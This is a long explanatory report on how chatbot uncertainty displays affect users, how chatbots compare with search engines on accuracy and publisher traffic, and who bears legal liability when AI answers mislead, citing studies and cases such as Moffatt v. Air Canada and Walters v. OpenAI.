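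Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed displays of uncertainty help users. They showed 192 Americans, none of whom worked in medicine, GPT-4o mini's answers to eight hard medical questions, and half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. A quarter of them saw no sign of uncertainty, and the other three groups each saw a different display. The whole-answer display was a bar showing the model's estimate of its uncertainty. The relation display was a diagram linking the main claim to the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty figure. The token display shaded words in red, using darker shades for less probable words.

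| | No display | Whole answer | Relation | Token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Correct final answers | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in their own answers (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Shading words made people agree with the model more often, in 73.0% of cases compared with 67.4% without an uncertainty display. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so participants trusted the model more but were no better at telling when it was right. This may be because marking a few words in red makes the others look reliable.

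The relation diagram did not change agreement but reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The paper's click rates vary between analyses, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Participants with the diagram did target their checking better, searching about twice as often when the model was wrong as when it was right, but their final answers were no more accurate.

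None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. One reason may be that Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used typical uncertainty estimates, which are overconfident, instead of picking good ones. The displays also differed in both their level of detail and the source of their figures, so the effects of the two can't be separated. The shading came from token probabilities, while the other displays used the model's own statements. The questions may also have been too hard. One participant reported checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right.

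### What "85% confident" means

People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Warren and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, interviewed eight chatbot users and showed them answers labelled with a percentage. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

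The team then surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. About 96% said they verified answers at least some of the time, mostly by searching online or checking the sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common methods. Yet 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, so people seem to want this information even though they don't often ask for it.

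In the main experiment, 5,151 people each saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong advice about the plant, for example, was to water it every day and put it in direct sunlight. Some participants saw only the answer, and others saw it with source icons, a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or wording that sounded sure or unsure.

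Among people who saw some sign of confidence, the level shown affected their accuracy ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. They rated right answers 3.77 out of 5 on average and wrong ones 3.62. The averages were the same for answers marked as high confidence (3.77) and low confidence (3.62).

Accurate labels might still be useful. The researchers attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the labels contained no information about which answers were right. Because the two effects added up, a label that was always correct would have widened the gap between right and wrong answers from about 0.15 points to about 0.3, which is still small on a five-point scale.

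On the next screen, participants learned whether the answer was right. The differences between the displays then disappeared. Trust fell by an average of 1.4 points if the answer was wrong and rose by about 0.5 if it was right. It fell more after a wrong answer given with high confidence than after one given with low confidence. This gives makers a reason not to overstate a chatbot's confidence, but the reason is weaker outside the laboratory, where users aren't shown afterwards that an answer was wrong.

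### Ten answers at once

A chatbot could show people how its answers disagree instead of reducing the disagreement to a number. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) had 19 people, nearly all graduate students, each try three versions: one answer from GPT-4, ten answers to the same question, and ten answers with the sentences they had in common highlighted in colour.

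The number of answers had no significant effect on trust, workload or how human the model seemed, though a study of 19 people could easily miss a moderate effect. In interviews, one participant who had seen conflicting answers to a logic puzzle concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another, who saw ten answers that agreed about the density of Jupiter, said "I wouldn't even check Google". A third took the agreement as a sign that the model was drawing on a reliable source.

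The puzzle shows why that inference is dangerous. Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, and Olive is the youngest in hers and has a sister. The question is who has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, but in the paper's example, eight of GPT-4's ten answers begin by naming Keira. Anyone who went with the majority would have been wrong. GPT-4 is an old model, and few current models would get this puzzle wrong, but the same thing can happen with any question a model usually gets wrong.

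Disagreement between answers didn't always make people suspicious either. One participant thought the varied answers to "Who invented the lightbulb?" showed how much the model knew. People asking for advice on work and life liked several suggestions to choose from, which is reasonable, because advice can vary without any of it being false.

### Telling people where to look

A figure or a coloured word still leaves readers to work out what might be wrong and how to find out. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, built a system that does some of this work for long answers:

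1. It picks out words, sentences and longer passages that might contain a mistake, along with statements that seem to conflict with each other.
2. A small statistical model estimates how likely each passage is to lack support, using signals such as token probabilities. The team used 7,059 labelled passages to train and test it.
3. A panel lists the most doubtful items first.
4. When the user selects an item, a card explains what might be wrong, such as a confusion of two places, and suggests a way to check it.

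The team tested U-Lens on 18 people, who had to prepare an AI-written text for a classmate but could check only five items. Each did this once with U-Lens and once with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same statistical model, so they differed mainly in presentation.

Participants wasted an average of 1.75 of their five checks on items without errors when they used the simple labels, and 0.13 when they used U-Lens. They also finished faster with U-Lens, in 22 minutes compared with 29. After checking an item, they judged it correctly 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but with so few participants this difference was not statistically significant.

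There is good evidence that U-Lens helps people find mistakes to check, but the evidence on whether it helps them judge those mistakes better is inconclusive. Finding mistakes may be the harder part for a reader with little time. Participants didn't follow the system blindly, since they chose its main suggestion for how to check an item less than half the time.

However, the benefit depends on which errors the list leaves out. The count of wasted checks excludes errors that U-Lens failed to mark, and one participant said there was "no way" they would verify an unmarked sentence. The answers also came from Qwen3-8B, a small model that makes many mistakes. A list of suspicious passages from a better model would contain more false alarms unless the uncertainty estimates also improved.

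### Wording that matches the confidence

Changing the wording of answers has produced the clearest gains in users' judgement. In an early experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording, which sounds less human, worked less well. This is a problem for critics who want chatbots to stop saying "I".

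In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assigned to their answers with people's estimates, after reading the models' explanations, of how likely those answers were to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated the answers' accuracy, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' probabilities did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

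The researchers then changed the explanations so that they sounded unsure when the answer had a low probability and sure when it had a high one. People's estimates moved closer to the models' accuracy, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A blanket warning can't help them do that, because it is the same for every answer. The labels in Warren's experiment couldn't either, because they were assigned without regard to the truth.

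When a model's wording matches its confidence, it passes on whatever information that confidence contains, including its errors. A chatbot that wavered between 1940 and 1950 would say it wasn't sure when the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened, which would give the reader a reason to look it up. If it had wrongly settled on 1950, it would give that date without hesitation.

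## How do language models compare with search engines?

A chatbot that is sometimes wrong may still be the best tool available if people would do worse with a search engine. Before ChatGPT existed, researchers were already arguing about whether language models should replace search engines, and there is now some evidence from tests of both.

### An expert or a list

*Rethinking Search*, a 2021 paper by Metzler, Tay and two others, all at Google, argued that people with a question want to ask an expert but settle for a search engine. According to the paper, a ranked list was fine for finding a home page or a shop. For other questions, users get a set of possible answers and have to work out which is right. Google already answered some questions directly from a database of simple facts, but the database covered only a fraction of what was on the web.

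"Rethinking Search: Making Domain Experts out of Dilettantes" (2021) called the language models of the time "dilettantes" because they wrote fluently but made things up and couldn't point to documents that supported what they wrote. The paper proposed dropping the search index and training a single model on the whole collection of documents. The goal was a system whose answers are as good as a human expert's, whether or not it understands anything. The model would also learn which document each fact came from, so it could cite evidence as a good Wikipedia article does. Today's products mostly keep the index and have a model write answers from the pages the search finds.

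Chirag Shah and Emily Bender of the University of Washington replied in *Situating Search* (2022) and returned to the subject in a second paper in 2024. They argued that besides getting answers, people who use a search engine compare sources, learn which ones to believe and come across things they weren't looking for, and that a system that returns a single written answer takes these opportunities away. Memon and West add that writing one answer means choosing some sources over others, which narrows what the user sees.

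Suppose a search for the year the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened returns the state's official history, which says 1940, above a travel blog that says 1950. A reader who notices the conflict learns the year and also that travel blogs can get dates wrong, which they wouldn't learn from a chatbot that just answered "1940".

Shah and Bender's argument depends on readers comparing results, but most attention goes to the top result, so many people never make the comparison. Ranked search also has faults of its own. According to Coghlan and colleagues, companies tune their rankings using the judgements of human assessors, who at Google follow a 168-page guide, so the guide's biases end up in the results. The usual test of a result is whether the page is about the right topic, and a false page can easily pass it. A company may also measure success by advertising revenue, and an industry exists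 to push its clients' pages up the list.

A search engine is also a black box to its users, because they can't see why it ranks one page above another. But they can still read both pages. With a chatbot, they also can't see how it turned the pages into an answer. This gives search an advantage, but only for people who open more than one page.

### Thirty questions about propaganda

According to *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026), NPR and NewsGuard put the same questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines in mid-July 2026. The questions covered 15 false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread since December 2025. For each story, one question was neutral ("did this happen?") and one assumed it was true ("why did this happen?"). Abu-Fadel gives the totals.

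| | Number collected | Failed to challenge the false story |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 180 | 12 (7%) |
| First pages of search results | 120 | 18 (15%) |
| AI summaries above the results | 62 | A higher share than the search results |

The chatbots' lead depends on how NPR defined failure. A results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass. The count of 12 for chatbots leaves out muddled answers. Chatbots clearly debunked the story about three-quarters of the time, so nearly a fifth of their answers were neither a clear debunking nor a complete failure. For instance, when asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI credited the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. It mentioned in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find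 official confirmation.

Counting muddled answers as failures would raise the chatbots' failure rate to about 25%, above the search engines' 15%. But a stricter rule would also raise the search engines' rate, since many users never reach the one good link on a results page. The fairest reading is probably that the chatbots usually gave a clear correction, while a results page often left the user to find one.

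There are other reasons for caution. All 30 questions come from 15 stories, so the answers are not fully independent. Including Yandex, a Russian search engine, among the four tested may have made ordinary search look worse than it is for Google users. Google also objected that such questions are rare.

Still, chatbots could plausibly do better on this kind of question. Coghlan and colleagues describe one type of search engine as a "Customer Servant", which returns whatever matches the words of the query. Someone who types "why did Ukraine bomb the monastery" into such an engine is likely to get pages that say Ukraine bombed it. A chatbot can reply that the question rests on a mistake, as a librarian might. It can also use a correction written in another language. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarised the only existing debunking of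 one conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish.

The AI summaries above search results varied a lot between search engines, so the claim that "AI summaries did worse than search" may not hold for all of them. Google showed an AI Overview for 27 of the 30 questions, and most of these corrected the false story. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, and most of its summaries did not correct the story. DuckDuckGo did better than Bing but worse than Google.

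Chatbots haven't always done this well. A NewsGuard audit in August 2025 found that they repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. The earlier chatbots often declined to answer, while the later ones answered every question. The audit used different questions and scoring from NPR's test, so we can't compare the two results to measure how much chatbots improved in the following year.

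### Before anyone has checked the story

An analysis by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, also from August 2026, is much less positive. For five months from February, the charity's reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about false claims just before publishing articles on them, and recorded 39 major errors. Grok, ChatGPT and a Gemini model all treated a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real, and Grok misidentified a video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as showing Tel Aviv.

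Full Fact didn't publish how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. It also didn't try the same questions on a search engine. But the details help explain why its results look so different from NPR's.

One difference is that Full Fact asked its questions before its own corrections were online, whereas NPR asked about stories that had been circulating for up to seven months. According to Abu-Fadel, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of the others. When Full Fact repeated its questions after publication, several models corrected themselves, often citing its articles, but others didn't. Two Gemini models still called a fake image of the Earth real, and Grok corrected one error about Zohran Mamdani but then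 denied that he was the mayor of New York.

The claims also differ in type. Of the 33 cases Full Fact lists from before publication, 27 involve a picture or video. OpenAI pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images, so a model may have answered without access to the image. Google complained that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said its website debunked the same claims when Google retested them. Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when many of the corrections were presumably online.

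A search engine would also have struggled in those first hours, because there was no correction to find. But a careful user who saw only social media posts in the results might take that as a warning, while a chatbot that says "this image is real" gives no sign that the evidence is thin.

Chatbots have other problems with recent news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit in which six commercial chatbots answered questions about emerging news. Their accuracy varied substantially between regions, and they handled imperfect questions poorly.

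### Speed, errors and learning

Propaganda tests evaluate a tool's output. Experiments that randomly assign people to use a language model or a search engine can also show how people use that output.

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues at Microsoft Research had people research and compare products, some with a traditional search engine and others with a search tool built on a language model. Those using the model finished faster, typed fewer but more complex queries and were more satisfied. Their decisions were about as accurate as the search engine group's when the model's information was reliable, but they tended to follow the model when it was wrong. The experiments began in 2023, and newer models make fewer mistakes, but there is no obvious reason to think people have become better at noticing the ones that remain.

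*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search on Depth of Learning* (2025), by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, reports seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants. People read about a topic through either a model's summary or ordinary web links, then wrote advice on it for someone else. Those who read summaries felt they had learned less deeply, and their advice was less detailed, less original and less likely to be followed by other people. The gap remained when both groups had seen the same core facts, and summary readers still reported shallower knowledge when the summaries came with links.

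This is the best support for Shah and Bender's argument, because it suggests that people learn something from finding and combining pages that they don't learn from reading a finished answer. However, the quality of someone's advice is an indirect measure of what they know, and the experiments tested people soon after they had read the material. The result also matters only to people who want to learn about a subject, not to someone who just needs the year a bridge opened.

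### What happens when Google answers first

The AI Overview combines the two tools. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested what it does to people's searching. They recruited 1,065 American users of the Chrome browser in January 2026, who installed an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. The extension did one of three things, chosen at random:

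- It left Google alone (396 people).
- It removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap (374 people).
- It sent every search to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like interface (295 people).

Overviews appeared, or would have appeared, on about 42% of searches. The table covers only those searches.

| | Overview shown | Overview removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on ordinary links to other sites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
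| Searches without any such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on advertisements, per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Overviews reduced clicks to other websites by 38%. On searches that wouldn't have triggered an overview, the two groups behaved almost the same, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the drop. Nearly all of the drop came from searches where the overview was at the top of the page, and the first ordinary result lost about half its clicks. People didn't make up for this by searching more.

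At the end, both groups rated their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. More than 95% of participants hadn't noticed any change to Google or weren't sure. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews take visitors away from websites without measurably improving the search experience.

That conclusion is fair, but the survey was crude. It covered two weeks of searching, most of which involved no overview, so it could easily have missed a small convenience on some searches. It also didn't test whether people had found the right answer. A missing click can even be a good sign. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) uses the term "good abandonment" for a search that ends without a click because the user already has what they need. In one experiment it describes, a ranking change raised clicks while estimated good abandonment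 fell.

Users rated AI Mode much lower, at around 3 out of 5 on the same questions, and many removed the extension or found ways around it. Those who stayed to the end presumably minded it least, so the true rating may be lower. But the experiment forced participants to use AI Mode for everything, including finding a home page, a task for which even Metzler and colleagues preferred a list. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who choose a chatbot for a particular question.

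*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), an observational study, found a similar pattern. Users clicked on a result in 15% of visits to pages without an overview and 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits, though the researchers counted only the first three links. Questions that trigger overviews may need fewer clicks anyway, so the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect.

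### The pages behind the answers

A written answer depends on pages that somebody had to research and publish. Xu and colleagues found visible advertising on 50.6% of the pages that AI Overviews cited, even though they counted all social media pages as having none. Pages with advertising earn money from visitors, and overviews reduce how many they get.

The total loss of visits is smaller than 38%, because most searches show no overview. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, people who saw overviews made about 51 visits to other sites from Google in two weeks. Without overviews they would have made roughly 7.6 more, so the overall drop was about 13%. The drop will grow if Google shows overviews more often. Links inside the overviews make up for little of it, since they brought only about 8% of all clicks, as Agarwal and Sen report in a later article. The researchers also found that visitors stayed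 about as long with overviews as without them, although Google has said that the remaining visits are of higher quality.

A publisher can't solve the problem alone. If a news site refuses to let Google use its articles in overviews, Google can write the overviews from other sites' articles. Users still have little reason to click, and the site that refused loses its citation too. If every good site refused, the overviews would get worse and Google might have to offer better terms, but no site gains by refusing first. Google has since given websites a way to opt out, and the title of a November 2026 study of that choice, *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, suggests that many haven't used it.

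Blocking AI companies more broadly also seems to hurt publishers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) reports that news publishers lost about 7% of their traffic within six weeks of blocking the programs that collect text for AI systems. This may be because chatbots then mention these publishers less, so fewer people think of visiting them directly. Publishers chose whether to block, so something else may have contributed to the decline.

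Payment for content could replace some of the lost advertising income. But Agarwal and Sen point out that a visit can also turn a reader into a subscriber, and that large publishers can negotiate for payment more easily than small ones.

None of these studies shows that fewer good pages are being written, and such a decline would take longer to appear. The danger is easiest to see with fact-checks. Models did better on false stories that a fact-checker had addressed, so part of the chatbots' success in the NPR test depended on work that someone else paid for. The official history of a bridge will probably survive a loss of web visitors because the state pays for it, but a small newspaper that sends a reporter to check a rumour may not.

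### Which tool for which question

A list of search results works better when the user wants a particular website or wants to choose between sources. Even people who like the idea of asking a model seem to want a list. Halstead, Green and colleagues (2025), in *From keywords to semantics*, held focus groups with 27 people who look for research data, such as statistics on fuel poverty. Participants found keyword searches frustrating and expected a model to speed up the search, but they still wanted a page of results so they could pick the dataset themselves. These findings describe what participants expected from a tool rather than what happened when they used one.

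The same focus groups suggest that a model works better than a keyword search for people who don't know what experts call the thing they want, because they can describe it in their own words. A model is also a good starting point for an established rumour or a question that may rest on a mistake. Caulfield recommends asking it to look at the evidence again after its first answer, and says the second answer is usually better.

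Either tool works for a simple fact that many sites agree on, though a language model's written answer is quicker. For understanding a subject, the learning experiments suggest that reading several pages is better, but a person could start with a model's summary and then read the pages it cites. During breaking news, especially with pictures, neither tool deserves much confidence until someone has traced where the picture came from.

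Some of the most important questions have the least evidence. Tests on product comparisons and propaganda are a poor guide to questions about a medicine, where the main risk is a missing warning. A chatbot may omit the warning, and a search engine user may never open the page that contains it. NPR also tested only in English. It mentions research in which models described China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese, so a chatbot that corrects a false story in one language may repeat it in another.

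## Who is responsible when an answer misleads?

Suppose a museum puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about local history. A teacher asks when the first Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened, and the chatbot wrongly answers 1950, which the teacher prints on a worksheet. The museum rents the chatbot's language model from an AI company, so the company, the museum and the teacher each had a chance to prevent the mistake.

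| Party | What it controls | What it can't easily know |
|---|---|---|
| The company that made the model | Training, testing, and who may use the model for what | What the museum's documents contain |
| The museum that deploys it | The chatbot's purpose, its instructions, the pages it retrieves, and any warnings | How training shaped the model |
| The teacher who uses it | The question, whether to check the answer, and what to do with it | Which answers are wrong |

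One company can fill two of these roles, as Google does with AI Overviews. The person harmed may fill none of the three, for instance when a model falsely accuses someone of a crime and that person's customers read the accusation.

### "Nobody could have known"

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that people are still responsible for a system when no one can follow how it works. The paper predates the popularity of chatbots, but it answers an excuse an AI company might give, that nobody is to blame for a particular false sentence because nobody can predict or explain what a language model writes. People build a system for some purpose, and by putting it to use they judge it good enough for that purpose. They must have had reasons for that judgement, which others can examine without understanding the machinery. If a lender's software learns that well-dressed people repay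 their loans, the lender doesn't need to trace the calculation to see that clothes don't make anyone creditworthy.

Kroll says that when inadequate technology is used, whoever controls it has committed malpractice, and that calling its effects unforeseeable "pre-apologizes for that system's failures". Doctors can't foresee every outcome either, but they still have to meet a standard of care.

The argument fits a system with one job, such as scoring loan applicants, better than a chatbot that answers questions about anything. Kroll points to aviation, where engineers start from properties that must always hold. For example, moving a cockpit control must move the right part of the wing. Engineers can then fit a second actuator in case the first fails. Nobody knows how to guarantee in the same way that every answer a chatbot gives is true, and its maker can't test it on every subject.

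But a maker can know that its model will produce some false sentences, and can count them, without foreseeing any particular one. It also decides whether the model should answer or decline questions about drug doses. So the excuse that it couldn't foresee a mistake fails, at least for the kinds of mistakes that testing would have revealed. Kroll accepts that demanding perfect foresight would be unreasonable, which leaves open how much care is enough.

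### How much checking to expect of users

Users bear some of the responsibility because they can often check an answer, as a teacher can look up a date. Only the user knows what depends on the answer. A chatbot can't tell whether someone asking about a dose is writing a novel or preparing an injection. Courts already expect professionals to check what a chatbot tells them. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

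Expecting everyone to check everything is much less reasonable. Suppose a million people each ask a chatbot a question and 2% of the answers are wrong. If each person spends two minutes checking, catching the 20,000 errors takes about 33,000 hours, or 100 minutes per error. That may be worthwhile for drug doses, but not for film titles. If the error rate falls to 0.2%, catching each error takes 1,000 minutes. Better models therefore weaken the case for blaming users who didn't check, even though each remaining error does as much harm as before.

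### A refund that didn't exist

The best-known decision on a misleading chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims ruling from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But the words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

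Moffatt bought flights there and back, and applied for the refund six days after the chat. The airline refused, though an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the argument to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information on it, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot.

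The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information on another part of its website. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to think one part of the website more accurate than another, or to check one against the other. Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff as well, but Rivers rejected this defence because the airline hadn't supplied a copy of them. He found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, and that this had cost them money. These are the main elements of negligent misrepresentation. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. (His sums contain two slips of $10, which left Moffatt $20 short.)

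The case is weak evidence about language models. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and *A Word of Caution*, a note from the law firm McMillan, points out that it may not have used AI at all. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But Rivers's reasoning would apply just as well to a language model, because it depends on whose website the customer was using. Moffatt didn't have to find out who had built the chatbot. If a supplier was at fault, the airline could more easily pursue it.

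### When warnings helped the maker

A year later, a court in Georgia reached the opposite result in *Walters v. OpenAI*. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI, even though Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, had found out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog.

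In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, each of which would have been enough:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT made things up, had seen repeated warnings, and was using a version whose information predated the lawsuit.
2. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault.
3. Walters admitted that the false accusation had done him no harm.

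On the second ground, Walters argued, much as Kroll might, that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would invent things. The court answered that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability, not negligence. To show negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and he had none. OpenAI's expert called the company's precautions industry-leading, and nobody contradicted him.

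That is a fair answer to Walters, but it doesn't answer Kroll, who wants companies to document why they thought a system was good enough to release. Such records could provide the evidence Walters lacked. Eric Goldman, a law professor, raises a concern about the court's test. If judges compare a company with the rest of its industry, OpenAI will nearly always pass, because it largely sets the industry's standard.

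The two cases conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because Moffatt lost money by believing the chatbot, while Riehl didn't believe ChatGPT and nobody lost anything. The warnings helped OpenAI because they were evidence of how Riehl, an experienced user, would have understood ChatGPT's answer. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) expects this defence to weaken as people come to trust AI more.

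### False accusations above the search results

An AI Overview reaches people who may never have chosen to consult a chatbot. In January 2026 a Munich publisher discovered an overview that appeared when someone searched for the name of its online shop with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of dubious practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions. It had mixed in information about other companies, and none of the linked pages connected them with the publisher. The publisher complained on 2 February, but a search eight days later still produced a similar text.

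On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. In German courts, a search engine normally has to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation, because it can't vet the whole web and the web would be unusable without it. The Munich judges held that neither reason applies to an overview. Google can compare its own text with the pages it is based on, and people can use the web without overviews. The publisher also couldn't have sued the owners of the linked pages, because they hadn't made the accusation.

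Google argued that informed users know to check the links. The judges replied that a false statement isn't lawful just because further research could refute it. They compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page, and said an overview would be far less useful if everyone had to check every link. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

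The order is an interim injunction that awards no damages, and Google has announced an appeal. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) objects that nobody can make AI answers completely correct. Google could drop overviews in Germany, but a chatbot company offers only generated answers, so it might have to leave the country. This seems too pessimistic. The judges had in mind roughly the comparison that the Washington University team made in its audit of overviews. Google could run a similar check before displaying an overview. This would take some time and money, but Google could limit it to accusations against people and companies. The check would have caught the Munich error, but it would miss a false accusation that also appears on a cited page.

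Suits in North America are moving slowly. The solar company Wolf River Electric says customers cancelled contracts after reading on Google that it had settled a lawsuit with Minnesota's attorney general, although the government had never sued it, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Unlike Walters, who suffered no harm, the company says it lost $24.7 million in 2024. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had asked too late to move it to federal court, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

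James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in Illinois over overviews that said he was serving a life sentence. A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Keene's amended complaint, filed on 14 October, alleges that false claims kept appearing until late September, long after he had told Google about them (Bot Mutiny, *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google*, 2026). If he can prove this, his case will be stronger than Walters's, because a company that has been told about a specific falsehood can't rely on its general efforts to avoid mistakes. But Google writes overviews afresh, so removing one may not stop the next from repeating the claim.

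Eugene Volokh, a law professor who follows libel suits over AI output, had counted nine in American courts by June 2026. In the newest two, the plaintiffs complain that AI summaries exaggerated accusations in real documents, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026). Volokh argues that AI companies can't use Section 230, which protects American websites from liability for what other people post, because the companies' own programs compose the text (Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026)).

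In a related case, a Delaware judge ruled on 24 July 2026 that the conservative activist Robby Starbuck could pursue a claim that Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, had falsely accused him of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck also accuses Google of deliberate bias, an allegation he got from the chatbot. The judge declined to dismiss that allegation before seeing evidence. The chatbot's statement should count for little at trial, since a model's account of its own workings is often just a plausible story.

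### What "AI can make mistakes" achieves

Most chatbots carry a short warning of this kind. It helped protect OpenAI in Georgia, but only together with Riehl's experience and his quick discovery of the truth. In Munich, the overview itself contained no sign that it might be unreliable, and the judges thought users had little reason to doubt it. Google warns that AI responses may include mistakes, but Search Engine Journal found that warning in the documentation for Google Search, where few people will see it.

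A more prominent warning might not protect a company either. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) quotes Volokh's point that people can sue over rumour and gossip because these do damage even though everyone knows they are unreliable. A customer who half believes that a solar company cheats people may well choose another one. And the victim never saw the warning or agreed to bear the risk. The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac says he lost a concert because of an overview that wrongly tied him to criminal offences. A notice telling the organisers to double-check would have helped him only if they had checked.

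Users can't tell from a general warning which answers to doubt, and if courts let companies use such warnings to shift the blame, companies may have less reason to reduce mistakes. With a specific warning, such as "none of the linked pages mentions this company", readers know what to check. But a company that can produce such a warning has already found the problem, and in a case like the one in Munich it should remove the accusation instead.

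### The rules in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required makers of chatbots to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty guards against programs posing as people, but does not address whether their answers are true. Most participants in the ten-country study rated a chatbot as conscious despite knowing what it was, so the notice may do little to change how people see it. Shneiderman's wording, which names the company behind a refusal, would at least show users whom to hold responsible. The Munich judges also found that the Act itself only allowed the publisher to complain to a regulator, but left other legal remedies intact.

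The EU's new product liability directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. A model's opacity can therefore count against its maker, as Kroll would want. According to the directive's preamble, a warning alone can't make a defective product safe.

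But the same preamble excludes mere information from the definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in 2021, under the old directive, when it ruled that wrong advice didn't make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes, and a reader suffered a painful reaction.

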